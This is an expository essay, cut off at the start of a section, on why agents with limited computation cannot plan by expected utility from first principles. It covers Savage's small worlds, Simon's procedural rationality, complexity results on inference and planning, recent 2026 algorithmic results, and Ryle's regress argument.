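# Why agents with limited computation cannot plan every action by expected utility, and what stored rules can do instead

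## What does it mean to plan by expected utility from first principles?

Expected-utility theory describes how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Economists and statisticians have long treated it as the standard account of rational choice, and many designers of AI programs start from it too. Its central rule is to take the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. This rule can be very hard to follow, because an agent may have every relevant fact and know exactly what it wants, yet still run out of time before it can work out which action is best.

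### Actions and policies

The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), with the sum running over all possible outcomes o.

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) measures how much the agent values that outcome. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "if the agent does a", but the interpretation changes which action has the highest expected utility only in special cases, such as games against someone who has already predicted the agent's choice.

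The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a simple example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. To the walker, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the values matter as well as their order. If the same three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks them in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

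Few choices are as isolated as this one. An agent usually acts, observes something, and acts again, and what it should do later depends on what it observes. A policy is a function that gives an action for every situation or history of observations the agent may meet. The expected utility formula still applies, with policies in place of actions and whole courses of events in place of outcomes.

Suppose the walker can check a forecast that predicts rain on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. There are now four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only when the forecast is for rain, or take it only when the forecast is for dry weather. Under the third policy, the walker has the umbrella in the rain with probability 0.54 (worth 5), gets wet with probability 0.06 (worth 0), carries the umbrella on a dry day with probability 0.08 (worth 5), and walks without it on a dry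 day with probability 0.32 (worth 10). The expected utility is 6.3, compared with 5 for the best choice without the forecast.

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954), the source of the theory's best-known axioms, treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision that leaves nothing to decide afterwards. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The seemingly single act of breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is really several, one of which is "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast."

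But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. If an agent makes ten yes-or-no observations before one yes-or-no choice, there are 1,024 possible records of what it has seen and 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits. The agent can avoid listing the policies by finding the best action for each record separately, but the number of records still doubles with each further observation.

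### Every fact available, and no answer in time

Planning from first principles means deriving the best action or policy from a description of the world, together with probabilities and utilities, with no stored advice about what to do. A chess player who planned this way would use the rules, the position and the values of a win, a draw and a loss, but not opening books or maxims about castling early.

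Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, gives the example of playing speed chess against a strong program whose code the player knows. The player can see the board and knows the rules, and the code determines how the program will reply, so the best move follows from what the player already knows. But to find that move, the player would have to work through the code to get the program's reply to each candidate move, then its reply to each possible next move, and so on towards the end of the game, all within a few minutes.

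In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White has a strategy that wins against any defense, or Black has one, or each side can force a draw. As Schwarz points out in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two perfect reasoners who cared only about the result would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move.

The speed-chess player lacks computation, which is easy to confuse with two other problems. One is lacking information, as the walker does about the weather. The other is having a model that leaves something out, as when the walker weighs rain against sun but never considers that the path may be closed. Expected-utility theory handles missing information well, by using probabilities, but it has no comparable device for missing computation.

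Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, illustrate the difference with two tasks that look almost identical. In both, an investor chooses among ten securities that each pay one dollar or nothing. In one task, each security has an even chance of paying, and the investor first sees 30 rounds of signals that are right 70% of the time. In the other, each security stands for an item with a stated value and weight, and it pays if that item belongs to the most valuable set weighing no more than 265 in total. Here the investor has all the data from the start but still has to work out which set is best. A natural shortcut, picking items in order of value per unit of weight, gives a set worth 322, while the best set is worth 375 and weighs exactly 265. With ten items a computer can try all 1,024 sets, but each extra item doubles the number.

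Strictly, expected utility theory assumes that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, an assumption usually called logical omniscience. Savage noted in a footnote that a logical person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". Someone who believed everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics could name the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Under the theory, an investor likewise cannot give each item a 50% chance of belonging to the best set if that set can be calculated from what the investor already knows.

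Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) illustrate the problem with a bet in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. The standard theory tells the agent to calculate the digit and take the first option if it is 1, which doesn't help an agent that cannot do the calculation. If no feasible method predicts such digits better than a coin toss, the sensible choice is surely the 0.6. But the standard theory cannot justify that choice, because it assumes a logically omniscient agent, for whom the digit's probability is already 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues note that even a perfectly accurate model of the world would not remove the difficulty.

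An incomplete model is a different problem, since more calculation within the model cannot reveal what it leaves out. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) likewise treats very large sets of options and doubts about the model as separate problems. In Savage's ideal, making an unstated consideration explicit never changes the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) holds that such changes do happen and that deliberators should enlarge their models over time.

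What follows is about limited computation. It discusses missing information and incomplete models only where they get mixed up with limited computation, as they do in Savage's own account of how anyone could use his theory.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage uses the proverb "Look before you leap" for the idea of deciding on a policy in advance, and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its limit, looking before one leaps means considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in full detail and against every way the world might be, and choosing one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is nothing like what a human being can do, not because one might later regret the choice. He adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess on this principle, however much they narrow the options.

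Savage proposes that people take problems one at a time. A person picks out a fairly simple problem, ignores nearly everything else, and plans ahead only within that "small world". Savage admits that he cannot give criteria for selecting small worlds, and he suspects that the selection depends on judgment and experience.

Later in the book he tries to work out when a small world is good enough. In his example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. The convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and the money's value depends on illness in the family and on inflation. Each outcome that counts as a sure prize in the small world is therefore a gamble in the larger one.

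Savage shows that a small world can satisfy all of his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks the vacation is as likely as not, and winning the convertible would be worth 3 to him with the vacation and 1 without it. He will prefer a ticket that wins the car if the vacation happens, which is worth 1.5 to him, to one that wins it if the vacation falls through, which is worth 0.5. If his small world treats the car as a prize of fixed value, these bets will imply by Savage's formula that the vacation has a probability of 0.75 (1.5 out of a total of 2), although Jones thinks it is 0.5. To rule out this fault, he would have to compare the small world with the larger one, which is the calculation he was trying to avoid.

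Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's followers apply his theory everywhere and have forgotten that he restricted it to small worlds. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs to define the terms. A world is small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are some bridges that nobody can cross in advance.

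On Binmore's reading, the decision-maker, Alice, does most of her reasoning before the axioms apply. She goes through every future course of events and asks herself what she would believe after it. Her gut answers will probably contradict one another, so she adjusts them, taking account of how much she trusts each, until they form a consistent set of probabilities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then merely saves her from remembering all the answers she has worked out. In a large world, Alice cannot finish going through every course of events. She will study the likelier ones more closely, and if one she neglected happens, she would be foolish not to think again.

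This account is partly a reconstruction. In the passage with the two proverbs, Savage writes about choosing policies and never mentions adjusting gut feelings. For that idea, Binmore relies on a summary of Savage's views that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957. The two also differ on chess, since Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition, whereas Savage names chess as a case where full foresight is out of reach. They seem to be measuring different things, because the rules of chess leave nothing unforeseen but searching the game takes an enormous amount of work. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) instead calls a world small if it is simple relative to the agent's cognitive ability. That sense is more useful for questions about computation, because the same problem can be small for a computer and big for a person.

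### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Savage kept expected utility as the standard of rationality but applied it to smaller problems, whereas Herbert Simon wanted a different standard. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon calls behavior substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals and circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

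He gives the example of someone who wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories between two bounds, and who knows the price and composition of every food on sale. The goal and the facts determine the answer, so there is only one substantively rational diet, whatever the person's ability to reason. Procedural rationality concerns how to find that diet and how much computing the search takes. The simplex algorithm is a good method for this problem.

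A traveling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. Some methods find the shortest route without listing them all, so the count alone does not prove the problem hard. Proving that takes complexity theory. Simon held that finding the best route is infeasible for large and complicated maps. He concluded that there is no point in prescribing the best solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. For such problems, a theory of rationality should describe efficient procedures for finding good solutions, even if they are not the best ones.

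In defense of expected utility, Schwarz argues that the principle specifies which act to choose but does not require the agent to find it by calculating. People who brush their teeth out of habit, or who stick to an earlier decision to go to the shop, may well be maximizing expected utility without calculating anything. If calculation takes time or effort, stopping to calculate may even be the worse option.

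That reply works for the teeth case but less well for another of Schwarz's cases, in which someone offers £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and allows ten seconds. Almost anyone can say "181 and 457", and saying it is the best act available. Hardly anyone will, but it would be odd to call people irrational for that.

Bossaerts and colleagues make a related objection to the idea that people merely choose as if they maximized expected utility. If the calculation is intractable, then choices that always matched its results would solve an intractable problem, however people made them. This seems right about choices that always match, but a habit may still pick the best act in the situations that actually come up, particularly if somebody did the calculating earlier. How well this can work depends on what the agent has stored, and in what form.

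Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts that doesn't specify what to do with them. Someone who can recite the rules of chess and the usual worth of each piece has declarative knowledge of the game. Procedural knowledge is an ability or method that produces action when the agent uses it. Simon's chess master has a great deal of procedural knowledge. He recognizes a familiar pattern on the board, recalls how to exploit it, and can play many weaker opponents at once, taking a few seconds per move.

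## How much computation does finding the best action take?

An agent that plans several steps ahead must choose an action for each observation it might make. Suppose it has two actions at every step and makes one of two observations after each action. It then has one decision point at the first step, two at the second (one for each possible observation), four at the third, and so on, for a total of 2^h − 1 in a plan of h steps. A policy picks one action at each decision point, so a three-step plan has 7 decision points and 2^7 = 128 possible policies, few enough to write out by hand. A ten-step plan has 1,023 decision points and 2^1023 possible policies, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

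A huge number of possible plans is weak evidence that planning by expected utility is hopeless, because a computer can sometimes find the best plan without checking them all. A driver who leaves a depot, makes 20 deliveries and returns can visit the stops in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A computer checking a billion orders a second would need 77 years to get through them. In 1962, Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster method, which uses dynamic programming. For every set of stops, and every stop in that set, the computer finds the shortest way to leave the depot, visit the whole set and finish at that stop, starting with single stops and building up to larger sets. The best route through eight stops that ends at a bakery consists of a best route through the other seven plus one last leg, so the computer can discard every worse way of covering those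 seven. For 20 stops this takes about a hundred million steps, or a tenth of a second. The same method solves the ten-step plan in 1,023 separate decisions, if the agent works backwards from the last step.

The delivery problem still becomes impractical with enough stops. Each extra stop slightly more than doubles the work, so 40 stops would take the same computer about five days and 60 stops more than 30,000 years. Perhaps a faster method exists that nobody has found. The number of routes between two towns on a road map also grows very rapidly with the size of the map, yet a navigation program finds the shortest one almost at once. Showing that a problem is hard therefore requires an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

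### The complexity classes

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps a method needs grows with the length of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that some method can solve in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. By convention, these problems count as tractable, although a method that needs n^50 steps would be useless in practice.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which takes a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three variables, and asks whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Anyone can check an assignment by reading down the list, but n variables have 2^n possible assignments. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,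 however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those it can solve in time at most 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length.

Each class includes the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in the class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is called complete. Since the classes consist of yes-or-no questions, theorists usually ask whether some policy has an expected utility of at least a given amount.

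Almost everyone in the field believes that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it, or even that P differs from PSPACE. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns polynomials that are easy to define but take very many additions and multiplications to compute. P ≠ NP does not follow from this result (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time, which implies that P differs from EXPTIME. An EXPTIME-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time method, while an NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problem has none if the usual conjectures are true.

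### Working out the probabilities

To compare actions, an agent needs the probability of each outcome. Many programs store probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that directly influence it. With 100 yes-or-no variables, each directly influenced by at most three others, the tables store at most 800 numbers, while listing the probability of every combination of values would take about 10^30.

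However, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks (calculating the probability of one variable from the tables) is NP-hard. His proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable of the formula becomes a node that is true with probability 1/2, and each clause becomes a node that is true if at least one of its three conditions holds. A last set of nodes combines the clause nodes to determine whether all the clauses are true. The probability that they are is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables, so it is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

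Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if all the clauses are true, at a price of half of 2^−n. The agent should buy the ticket if the formula has at least one solution and decline it otherwise. Deciding whether to buy is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, even though the agent knows every number in the network and has only two actions to choose from.

When the stakes of a bet are this small, a rough probability is sometimes enough. An agent can run the network forwards 10,000 times, tossing the coins afresh each time, and estimate the probability of any outcome to within about one percentage point, however many variables there are. This method fails once the agent has observed something unlikely, because almost none of the simulated runs will match the observation.

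Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability with an error of less than one half is NP-hard, so no cleverer method avoids the problem in general. An agent can guarantee an error of at most one half by always answering "50%". To see why doing better is hard, suppose the agent learns that either the coins satisfied the formula or an unrelated event with a probability of only 2^−2n occurred. If the formula has a solution, the coins almost certainly satisfied it, since even a single solution gives that outcome a probability of 2^−n. If the formula has no solution, the coins cannot have satisfied it. The probability that they did is therefore either close to 1 or exactly 0, and even a very crude estimate is enough to tell whether the formula has a solution. The stakes that depend on this estimate can be arbitrarily large.

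Both results concern networks in general, but exact inference is fast when the connections form a tree or something close to one. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, and the standard exact methods take time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the number of variables.

### Planning and games

Finding the best action can be hard even when each action has one known result and the agent only wants to reach a goal. Classical planning programs address this problem. They describe a situation by a list of facts that are true or false, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. This is partly because the shortest plan can be very long. For example, if thirty facts act as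 the digits of a binary counter that the agent must advance one step at a time, the plan can have more than a billion steps. Giving the goal a utility of 1 and everything else 0 turns this into an expected-utility problem, so maximizing expected utility is at least as hard.

When actions have uncertain effects, the difficulty of planning no longer depends on a conjecture. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that, if the agent always sees the full situation, deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete. As before, the problem description lists facts and actions rather than every possible situation.

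Finding the best policy is harder when the agent cannot fully observe its situation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) studied problems in which the input lists every situation explicitly and the number of steps is at most the number of situations. If the agent can see which situation it is in, finding the best policy takes polynomial time. If it gets only partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. This dependence on history also limits how small a stored policy can be. For problems with no bound on the number of steps, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, meaning that no program, however slow, answers this question correctly every time. An agent that discounts future rewards can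 still compute a policy as close to the best as it likes, since it can ignore everything beyond some distant date.

In the best-known result about games, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position, which may have any number of pieces but only one king on each side. Their version leaves out the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With a suitable version of that rule, games could not last long enough for the proof to work, and the problem would be in PSPACE. Like Littman's result, theirs would hold even if P equaled NP. But it does not apply directly to the ordinary 8 × 8 game, which has a finite number of positions and so, in principle, a finite table of best moves.

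The relevant measure for ordinary chess is how long a particular program takes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. They add that choosing which calculations to perform is often harder than the problem it is supposed to simplify.

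AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the extreme case. It starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every program that might be generating its observations and rewards, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the whole mixture. No computer can do this, because computing the exact weights requires knowing which programs would run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each of them t steps, but it needs on the order of t × 2^l steps for every action. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301.

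### When the whole problem fits in a table

The result about agents that see their situation is encouraging but limited. It applies to Markov decision processes, which are decision problems written out as tables. For every state s and action a, the table gives an immediate reward r(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. Finding the best policy only requires finding v(s), the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can get from each state.

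Linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of variables subject to straight-line constraints, solves this directly. In the formulation that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents, the computer minimizes a weighted sum of the values v(s), subject to one constraint for every state and action:

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

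Any values that meet all the constraints are at least as high as the most the agent can achieve, and the lowest such values equal it. With these lowest values, an action whose constraint holds with equality is a best action in its state.

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programming takes polynomial time. This settled the matter for tables, except that it left open whether a strongly polynomial method exists, one in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. In Khachiyan's method, that number may also grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

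For decision problems, the digits of the discount factor are often the ones that cause trouble. Value iteration, a popular method, starts with a guess at the values and improves them in repeated sweeps through the table. Each sweep multiplies the error by the discount factor, γ. Making the error a million times smaller takes about 13,800 sweeps if γ is 0.999 and about 13.8 million if it is 0.999999, so three more digits make the work a thousand times longer. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration, which improves a whole policy at a time, is strongly polynomial if the discount factor is fixed in advance. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers showed in 2012 that policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds if the discount factor is part of the input.

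On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Through the formulation above, it applies to every table of this kind, whatever the discount factor. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a companion result, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in two-player games with chance moves where both sides see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. So an opponent no longer makes table-form problems intractable in theory. However, *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves that one simple, familiar method of improving strategies is not strongly polynomial, even in games without chance.

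None of this makes the table smaller. A warehouse robot that keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and one that keeps track of 100 has about 10^30. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the table therefore takes time exponential in the number of facts, and Littman's theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid this for every such problem. The new result is a major advance in optimization, but problems written out as tables were already tractable. Agents with limited computation mostly fail on problems whose tables are too large for anyone to write down.

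### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but the fastest one could still take less than exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some constant ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(εn). For a quarter of a century researchers used it to derive precise lower bounds on the time needed to solve other problems.

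On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic released another later that month. Both count the satisfying assignments of a formula in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but the hypothesis ruled out even that.

The loss of the hypothesis also weakens a result that bears directly on expected utility. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed in 2010 that, if the hypothesis holds, an inference algorithm for arbitrary Bayesian networks can be efficient only where the treewidth is small. Inference on networks with large treewidth is still NP-hard, but the claim that efficient inference requires small treewidth now needs a new argument.

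The refutation also extends well beyond 3-SAT. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proved that if a computer can check a guess in t steps, another can determine in time 2^O(t/√log t) whether a correct guess exists. Trying every guess is therefore never the best general method, for plans as well as formulas. The saving in the exponent is modest, though. Even when t is 10^30, √log t is only about 10, so the time falls from 2^t to 2^(t/10), ignoring the constant in the bound.

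The theorems of Cooper, Dagum and Luby, Bylander, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so they are unaffected. The EXPTIME results rely on no conjecture. Much of the finer theory also survives in slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose falling back on Weak ETH, which says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. They proved it equivalent to a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. For a traveling salesman whose n cities are points on a flat map, ETH implied that the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to √n. Weak ETH still rules out exponents such as n^0.49.

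Researchers may not trust a conjecture that differs so little from a refuted one, and some have looked for other assumptions from which to prove the bounds. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers many of the old bounds from the assumption that no algorithm can find k mutually connected nodes in a network in time bounded by a function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Several of these bounds concern problems on networks of a given treewidth.

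The refutation will not make programs noticeably faster in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proved running time beats that of the best earlier methods. Even after Majdoddin improved the algorithm considerably, the threshold for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables is about 2^420 clauses, or roughly 10^126. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables, a number with more than two billion digits. Better constants will not close the gap, since Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm with the same grid design can beat the earlier methods on general formulas below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's version needs even larger formulas to beat them.

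### Choices that come apart

An agent can often choose correctly without calculating any expected utility in full. Someone deciding whether to buy a coat does not need to estimate how good the rest of the century will be with the coat and without it. Nearly everything is the same in both futures and cancels out, so the buyer only has to compare warmth, looks and money. This works because the coat's effects are local and the buyer's values are roughly additive, so the value of being warm does not depend on who wins an election abroad.

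When values do not add up in this way, even a choice with simple probabilities can be intractable. Suppose a traveler has many either-or choices about what to pack, such as boots or sandals, and a tent or a hammock. Exactly one of a long list of mishaps will happen, all equally likely, and each item protects against some of them. The traveler cares only about being protected against whatever happens, and being protected twice is no better than once. The expected utility of a packing list is the share of mishaps that at least one item covers, which is easy to calculate for any given list. Finding the best list is NP-hard, even if only two items could help with each mishap, because it is equivalent to choosing values for the variables in a logical formula to satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each either-or choice is a variable and each mishap is a clause. If a second protection were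 worth as much as the first, the traveler could make each choice separately by counting the mishaps that each item covers.

Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022) turns this contrast into a theorem. If a person's choices in decisions with many parts satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and an efficient procedure could produce them, then a form of choice bracketing would produce the same choices. Choice bracketing means splitting a large decision into smaller ones instead of weighing all the combinations together. The theorem depends on a standard assumption that certain problems are hard, since the packing problem would be easy if P equaled NP.

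The theorem shows that for values like the traveler's, an agent that always chooses efficiently cannot also maximize its own expected utility in every case. This does not mean that sensible people must bracket, and Camara argues that it may be better to give up the axioms. If each mishap has two possible remedies from different choices, a traveler who tosses a coin for each choice will cover three quarters of the mishaps on average. Smarter shortcuts do better. The resulting choices may look inconsistent to an observer who tries to infer a utility function from them, but they can leave the traveler better off than considering each item separately. The theorem also assumes that the person must cope with a wide range of menus, so it may not apply to someone who faces only a few kinds of decision.

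### Hard problems and the cases that come up

All these theorems describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs might never come up in practice.

Simon's traveling salesman example supports this point. In 1954, 22 years before Simon called finding the best route infeasible on large maps, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities by solving a linear program and adding constraints that excluded impossible solutions. In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues used a much more developed version of the same idea to find a tour of 85,900 points and prove that no shorter one exists. For that many points, dynamic programming would have needed a number of steps more than 25,000 digits long.

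Other problems that are hard in the worst case are also routinely solved in practice. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams says that people solve satisfiability problems all the time and use them for verification, such as checking that a design meets its specification. The simplex method, George Dantzig's original algorithm for linear programs, takes exponential time on inputs that Victor Klee and George Minty constructed in 1972. But Sophie Huiberts says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast."

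In November 2026 OpenAI proved that no version of the simplex method that moves only from corner to corner of the feasible region can run in polynomial time. Huiberts thinks this hardly matters in practice. The smallest bad example in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real solvers don't move only between corners. They shift the constraints slightly, which provably makes the method run in polynomial time. Smoothed analysis generalizes this idea by measuring a method's average running time after small random changes to the worst possible input. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) applies it to methods for solving deterministic games.

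So an agent cannot learn from a proof of hardness how large a problem it can manage. It can learn this only from experience with the problems at hand, and attempts have repeatedly succeeded where pessimists expected failure. Even EXPTIME-hard problems can be solved at some sizes. Checkers is EXPTIME-complete on an n × n board, yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007, after years of computing, that the 8 × 8 game is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

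Hard cases can still be common. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque generated random 3-SAT formulas in 1992 and found that the difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. When there are few clauses, many solutions exist and a program soon finds one, and when there are very many, it soon finds a contradiction. Random formulas between these extremes, at about 4.3 clauses per variable, are very hard. An agent's opponent may also look for hard cases on purpose, as cryptographers do.

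The record tour also took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. That much computation is reasonable for a route that someone will use many times, but a driver who has just found a road closed can't wait for it. Standard heuristics find tours within a few percent of the shortest in a tiny fraction of the time, which would be good enough for most drivers. Simon was wrong about how large a map has to be before the best route is too hard to find, but his reason for studying procedures still holds. The salesman's problem is also unusually simple, since the distances are known, nothing happens by chance, and the whole plan is a single list. An agent that has to react to what it sees needs an action for each thing it might see, and it may have to choose the next one within seconds.

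## Why is knowing the facts not enough for acting?

A driver at a closed road may have a complete map, an accurate list of deliveries and a clear aim, and still not know which way to turn. Philosophers and AI researchers have explained this gap in three ways, which they often fail to distinguish. According to the regress argument, an agent needs the ability to apply facts in addition to the facts themselves. According to the work argument, working out an action from the facts can take more computation than the agent has available. According to the execution argument, an agent may know which action is best without knowing how to carry it out. All three are partly right, but only the work argument gives an agent much reason to store many ready-made rules.

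### The regress argument

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). But it does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks it to accept also that if A and B are true, then Z is true (C). The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles adds that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true (D). Months later, Achilles has about a thousand such premises in his notebook.

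Giving the Tortoise another premise will not help, because it never makes the step from premises to conclusion, and writing that step down only adds another premise. Likewise, a database that contains every law of logic as a sentence produces no proofs until a program reads and applies those sentences.

Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about action in a lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that people can act intelligently without first considering some truth about what to do. People can consider truths well or badly. For example, a chess player who knows a hundred maxims may think of the wrong one. If considering a truth well always required considering another truth first, nobody could ever begin to act.

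A version of Ryle's argument applies to agents with limited computation. Using a fact is an operation, so an agent that had to consult another fact before every operation would never finish. An agent must therefore perform at least one operation without consulting any fact about how to do it. Ryle himself was not describing mechanisms inside the head, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against bringing mental representations into his dispute. Philosophers also disagree about how to reconstruct his argument, as the encyclopedia's *Knowledge How* explains.

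This argument is sound, but its conclusion is weak. In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) concludes from the regress that at least some skills must work without instructions, but one such skill could be enough. A universal computer, which can run any program it receives as data, can be very small. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described one with four states, six symbols and 22 instructions. An agent with such a machine built in could keep everything else it knows as text for the machine to read, so the regress argument gives it no reason to store a rule about castling early or about closed roads.

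Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts, and they reject the regress argument against this view. In an example they borrow from Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because they know that this opens the door, but they need not think about that fact. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that using a fact always means considering it first, but a mechanism is still needed to turn the knowledge into movement.

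The built-in procedure could even solve problems it knows nothing about. Universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, works on any problem where the agent can check a proposed solution. For example, the agent might look for a plan whose expected utility is at least a certain amount, provided it can calculate the expected utility of any given plan. The search runs every possible program side by side and gives a program of l bits a share of about 2^−l of the running time. (No program may be the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.) If some program of l bits would find and check a solution in t steps, the whole search finds one in about

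t × 2^l steps.

The search is therefore slower than the best program by a factor that does not depend on the size of the problem but doubles with every extra bit of the program's length. If the best program has 20 bits, the search takes about a million times as long as running that program. If it has 1,000 bits, the search is as impractical as Hutter's computable version of AIXI.

So a few lines of code and a statement of the problem are enough in principle, but the search almost always takes too long to be useful. An agent that searches this way meets every demand of the regress argument, yet it would take billions of years to decide what to do at the closed road.

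### The work argument

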